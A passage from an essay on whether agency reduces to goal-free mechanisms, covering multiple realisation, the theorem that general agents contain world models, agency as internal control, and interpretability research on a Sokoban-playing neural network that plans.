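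Whether ascribing beliefs to Ann helps predict her still depends on the predictor. A computer with unlimited time could predict her from her molecules and would gain nothing by ascribing beliefs to her. Once we specify how much time and memory the predictor has, the answer is an ordinary fact, just as it is a fact whether a tower is visible to the naked eye from ten miles away. Abstraction also needs no agent. Wentworth's outlier detector lights its lamp in response to a coarse feature of ten thermometers, although nothing in it has a goal.

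Others propose tests that don't mention a predictor. Under one test, a system has a goal if it would adapt its behaviour to reach the same result in different circumstances, for instance by going round an obstacle. The committee member passes this test, since she would raise her left arm if her right were in plaster. Under another, a system has a changeable set of preferences if altering some part of it would make it pursue a different result in the same flexible way. These tests also avoid the circularity, because they concern what would happen, whether or not anyone tries it.

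They do less well at picking out agents. A thermostat passes both. It runs the boiler longer when a window is open, and turning its knob changes the temperature it maintains. Beer's organism is more complicated, but it has no known setting that would make it pursue diamonds. Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as the same result. A stone rolling downhill can reach the bottom by different routes around the trees, and we need a reason for not calling the bottom its goal.

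Another proposal compares a system's achievements with those of simple programs. Garry Kasparov's chess moves are better than those of any simple program, so, on this proposal, something more than a simple mechanism must be choosing them. So that the judgment doesn't depend on the observer's skill at chess, one can measure how complex a program has to be to play as well as he does, counting both its length and its running time. But someone has to choose the task, and the result depends on that choice. If the task is staying in place, for example, a stone does it perfectly without any program.

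The essayist who proposed that agency is bugs and uncertainty tried to build the concept up from physics. First, the world must be regular enough to describe without listing everything in it, since otherwise nothing could contain a useful model of its surroundings. It must also contain lasting structures that use up free energy, which is energy available to do work. Stars do this, so it isn't enough for agency. An agent is, roughly, such a structure that also contains a small model of the relevant part of the world and uses energy to preserve both the model and itself. The essayist admits that the outline has many gaps but sees no circularity in it.

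The construction could become circular again through the word "model", if a structure counts as a model only when somebody reads it as one. Tree rings vary with past weather, but they model it only for a person who studies them. The methyl tags in *E. coli* record past food levels, and the cell uses that record to steer towards food whether or not anyone reads it. The construction avoids the circularity if a model is a record that a system uses to keep itself going. It then comes close to the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, who wanted individuality to be independent of observers for the same reason. It probably excludes most simulated organisms, which use no energy to preserve themselves.

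Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of agents, accepts part of the circle. She argues that before doing physics, we need to know what a theory is and how to tell true theories from false ones, and this already involves an agent with hypotheses and choices. The agent who holds the hypotheses is therefore fundamental in her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism. But the hypotheses describe the universe from outside and don't have to mention that agent. The agent can work out its place in the universe from knowledge of its own program. Other agents are programs that the universe is running and that score highly on a measure of agency, so they emerge from the physical description much as rocks do. That description is still a belief of the agent who holds it, so the theory doesn't eliminate agency entirely.

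Kosoy's view resembles the dual standpoint theories defended by Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, who hold that we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do. The committee member can't decide how to vote just by predicting how she will vote. Critics complain that these philosophers refuse to explain how anyone controls her actions in a world of events that cause other events. Kosoy comes closer to an explanation, because she says what every other agent is.

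Her argument shows that every theory belongs to someone, but this is as true of theories of rocks as of theories of agents. It doesn't follow that rocks need a theorist, or that theorists aren't made of cells. If Ann and Ben both use Kosoy's theory, Ann is fundamental in her own account and emergent in Ben's. Kosoy expects different agents in one universe to agree about which programs the universe is running. If they do, Ben's account can cover everything Ann does, including how she describes the world, without treating her as fundamental.

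One contributor to the discussion remembered being puzzled about how a computer could obey orders. Each programming language seemed only to translate its commands into a simpler language, so something at the bottom apparently still had to obey. He stopped being puzzled when he learned how a simple processor works and saw that none of its circuits obeys anything. The same may be true of describing. If parts that describe nothing can together produce a describer, then she can explain herself and others in terms of those parts, even though only a describer can give the explanation.

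## From one explained agent to agency in general

Suppose a simulation produced an organism that everyone accepted as an agent, and researchers explained everything it did as an agent in terms of parts that had no goals. This would refute the claim that agency never reduces to processes that are not agents, but it wouldn't prove that agency always reduces to such processes.

Explaining even one agent could still matter a great deal, because many arguments against reduction apply to every agent if they apply to any. One such argument is that parts which want nothing can't add up to a whole that wants something. A single explained agent would refute this argument for all other agents too. An opponent would need a new argument, based on something the explained agent lacks.

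### What an opponent could still say

An opponent could reasonably deny that the organism is an agent, provided the reason doesn't depend on how well we understand its mechanism. Jaeger, for example, requires an agent to make its own physical parts, which excludes simulated organisms whether or not anyone has explained them. But bacteria meet his requirement, so a complete explanation of a bacterium would raise the same problem. It is harder to defend no longer calling something an agent once its workings are known, because that makes agency irreducible by definition.

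Opponents of reduction can also reply that the explanation is incomplete, and often it is. Beer left one interneuron out of most of his analysis, and the adaptation rule for *E. coli* doesn't cover how the cell feeds and grows. But a gap in an explanation is evidence of irreducibility only if there is reason to think research won't fill it. Opponents should therefore name something the organism does as an agent that its mechanism can't account for. This is especially hard in a simulation, where every step follows from the rules.

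The opponent could also accept that this agent has been explained but hold that human agency is different in kind. People weigh reasons, plan years ahead and sometimes reject their own desires. This is probably the most defensible response, since none of the organisms discussed so far does any of that. But it concedes that acting for goals doesn't require anything irreducible. The opponent then has to say what else people have, and why their parts couldn't supply it. People also descend from simpler organisms and each grow from a single cell, which raises the question of when the new kind of agency begins. This response couldn't protect Steward's whole view, because she counts spiders as agents too.

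### Many mechanisms for one capacity

Even if we could explain every agent completely, the explanations might have little in common. A pendulum clock keeps time with a swinging weight and a quartz watch with a vibrating crystal. An engineer can explain both fully, but there is no single mechanism of timekeeping.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used multiple realisation to attack the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives his argument in essentially this form:

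1. Distinct kinds of physical state can realise any given kind of mental state.
2. If distinct kinds of physical state can realise a kind of mental state, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So no kind of mental state is identical to any one kind of physical state.

The argument is valid, and a weaker first premise would be enough to refute the identity theory. The theory claimed an identity for every kind of mental state, so a critic needs only one exception. If people and octopuses both feel pain, and different physical states produce it, then pain is not identical to either of those states. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to sciences such as psychology. He thought reductionism was too strict a requirement for them, since a psychological law can be a good one even if no single kind of physical state matches the states it mentions.

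Jaegwon Kim was among those who replied early on that the different realisers may have something in common, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* reports. If they do, the common feature might be the physical kind that Putnam thought was missing. Kim also defended what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* calls the "local reduction move", in which we can reduce human pain to one kind of state and octopus pain to another without needing a reduction that covers both.

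Explanatory reduction requires only local reductions. *E. coli* and Goldstein and Soyer's virtual bacteria stay near food through opposite responses, and biologists can explain each response without appealing to a goal. Putnam's argument is a problem only for those who want to define agency as one particular mechanism. A collection of local explanations doesn't tell us why all these systems count as agents, but a definition such as that of Barandiaran and colleagues can. Each local explanation then shows how one mechanism meets the definition.

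Most philosophers treat multiple realisation as an empirical claim, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Water turned out to be H₂O everywhere, but memory probably depends on different processes in different creatures. Researchers could discover that agents, too, have more in common than their variety suggests.

### Whether capable agents must contain a model of the world

There is an old argument that all agents must have at least one thing in common. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, usually summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the proof establishes much less. It shows that, under strong assumptions, the regulator must respond to each state in one fixed way. A regulator that responded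 to every state in the same way would meet this condition, but it would hardly be a model. Richens and colleagues prove a different result, with a more demanding idea of an agent and a more definite conclusion.

Their world has a finite number of states, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. At each step, the agent sees the whole state and takes one of at least two actions. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities never change. The agent also accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

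Richens and colleagues require the agent to be competent at every goal up to some depth n. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem is that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of this probability, with

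|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.0068 for depth 10,001. Together, the estimates for all the transitions form a world model sufficient to simulate the environment.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch 30% of the time, and an experimenter doesn't know this figure. The experimenter has the robot press either a red or a green button and then pull the lever ten times. If the robot pressed red, it succeeds when the hatch opens at most r times, and if it pressed green, it succeeds when the hatch opens more than r times.

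| Limit r | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after green | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |

In a hypothetical example, a perfect robot switches from green to red when r reaches 3. It would switch there only if the hatch's chance of opening were between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the experimenter can infer that range from the robot's button presses, without watching the hatch or looking inside the robot. More pulls would narrow the range. An imperfect robot might switch a little early or late, which would make the estimate less exact.

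Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about it. Even so, the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't cover most of the organisms in the earlier sections. *E. coli*, Beer's circle catcher and the relearner in Avida can't accept instructions. A second theorem concerns agents whose goals must all be met in the next step. Such an agent can be perfect even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work.

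*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds that the agent can't fully observe. It also shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a limit for imperfect agents that choose actions from only the present state and the goal. For any failure rate below 100%, some sufficiently deep goal will make such an agent do worse. The paper's method therefore tests the agent's knowledge one transition at a time. It uses the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent has learned but can't be used to discover an unknown world.

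*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a parallel result. To do well under enough different changes to its environment, an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

These results suggest that very capable agents in the same world share some information, but not that they share a mechanism. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Even a table listing an action for every possible history and goal would encode one. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no real table could be large enough, but the theorem doesn't exclude such a table. The world-model theorem is therefore compatible with multiple realisation. It gives researchers a model to look for inside a capable agent, but they still have to find out how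 the agent's parts store the model and what they do with it.

### Whether to start with an amoeba

If general agents need a world model and simple ones don't, explaining simple agents might be a poor way to understand people. Contributors to an online forum argued about this after one of them claimed that nobody can understand human agency without first understanding amoeba agency. He thought the two differed only in degree, and suggested that denying this was close to believing that humans have souls and other animals don't.

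One reply was that agency may appear only above some threshold of complexity, and that amoebas may fall below it. Without a threshold, there would be no clear reason to study agency in amoebas but not in electrons. The first contributor was happy to take up the question of electrons, because finding the threshold would be a good place to start.

Another critic compared the claim to saying that nobody can understand digital addition without knowing how the Mesopotamians kept accounts with clay tokens. Most people learn addition by counting things, and the history of accounting is full of details that have nothing to do with addition. He also said that an amoeba may be simpler than a person as an object but harder to understand as an agent, partly because people can write down their reasoning. Similarly, a short program written to add two numbers is easier to follow than the register readouts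 of a highly optimised one, even if only the optimised program is used in practice.

Defenders of the amoeba replied that anyone who fully understands digital addition already understands what is essential in the clay tokens. But if we had never understood addition and had only a mysterious board of blinking lights to study, they said, going back to the tokens might be a good idea. They thought we are in roughly that position with agency. The critic agreed that studying amoebas could be useful, if only to find out what they lack.

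The critic seems right that a reductionist about human agency doesn't have to begin with single cells, since someone can explain how a person plans without knowing anything about amoebas. But the comparison with clay tokens doesn't count against reduction. We can understand how a computer adds without studying clay tokens, and the workings of simple circuits still explain the addition. Similarly, being able to understand people without studying amoebas doesn't show that people have something their parts can't explain.

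### Agency by degrees

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) develop the idea that simple and complex agents differ in degree. In their theory, a system is goal-directed if it returns to its course after a disturbance and can find that course from different starting points. Something larger than the system, which they call a field, guides it. Dung beetles, for example, use polarised light in the sky to walk away from a dung pile in a straight line. When researchers used shields to block the beetles' view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way.

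On this theory, a system is an agent to the extent that its guidance comes from inside it. A rock falling down a well has almost no agency, because gravity guides it and it guides no part of itself. A bacterium has some, because it controls its flagella. A beetle has more, because its brain contains several layers of control that guide one another, and it has separate systems for steering round obstacles and finding mates. People have the most layers, so they generally have the most agency.

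Babcock and McShea think that agency requires control and that determinism doesn't threaten it. In an example they borrow from Dennett, someone who throws dice in a deterministic world determines how they land but doesn't control it. If she could control the dice, the outcome would be just as determined, but she would be an agent with respect to it. On this account, A controls B if changes in A reliably lead to changes in B. A deterministic simulation can contain plenty of control in this sense, but Steward would say it contains no agents.

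Babcock and McShea's theory implies, surprisingly, that hurricanes have a degree of agency, because the rotating storm guides its own eye. It also implies that a bacterium has more agency when there is no food gradient to follow, and that a beetle has more when it can't see the sky, even though it then wanders aimlessly. Babcock and McShea accept this and hold that an organism often does better by giving up some of its agency to its surroundings. But if agency is the capacity to act for goals, it is hard to see how covering a beetle's eyes could increase it. The theory seems to measure independence from the surroundings, which is only part of agency.

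A scale of agency would still weaken the claim that human agency differs in kind from that of other animals. If people differ from beetles only by having more layers of control, an explanation of a beetle could in principle be extended one layer at a time. However, a gradual scale can still include a threshold, just as water warms gradually and then boils. To find out whether there is a threshold between beetles and people, researchers have to explain more of the abilities that are supposed to separate them.

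### A network that plans

Planning is one such ability, and the closest thing to a full explanation of it is for a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Reinforcement learning, rather than evolution, shaped the network by adjusting its connections to increase its reward. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a procedure for planning.

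In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of this kind. The network keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from these numbers whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. These did much better than classifiers given only the board. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and to replace a route when it turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

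To test whether the plans affected what the network did, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They changed the numbers on a few squares to represent "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random changes of similar size.

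| Layer of the network | Player walked the long way | After random changes | Box went the long way | After random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore acts on its plans, at least much of the time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had found that a similar network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. That network also sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

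Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the plans form. The network's internal state contains 96 channels, each a map of the board. A high value on one square of a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some connections extend a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so another route can replace it. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

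They tested this account by interfering with the network. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. When they cut the connections through which one route suppresses another, both routes stayed active. When they made the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 board. They studied one network in detail and found the same main features in four separately trained networks. The explanation is partial because they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

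The Sokoban network is closer to the standard theory of action than Beer's circle catcher is. It has internal states that represent what it will do and cause it to do it, whereas Beer found no straightforward counterpart of a decision in the circle catcher. The competition between routes also resembles a choice. Yet each part of the network only raises or lowers numbers according to other numbers nearby, and none of them wants the boxes on the targets.

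The network also illustrates multiple realisation. DeepMind's program MuZero plans by searching a tree of possible moves with an explicit model of the game, whereas the Sokoban network extends many pieces of a route at once. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network's connections encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain why that part is there, because the network learned only one kind of task and doesn't accept arbitrary goals.

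The network's goal still comes from the researchers, who chose the reward, and it doesn't need to solve puzzles to survive. But it didn't simply learn a copy of the reward. Each step lowers its reward by 0.1 points, yet the route channels don't record how long a route is. The network tends to take short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and can then suppress longer ones. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

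Sokoban is also a very small world, with fixed rules and only four moves. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan in any environment. Someone who thinks human agency is different in kind can no longer cite planning ahead as the difference, but they could still cite the ability to ask whether a puzzle is worth solving, which nobody has found in this network.
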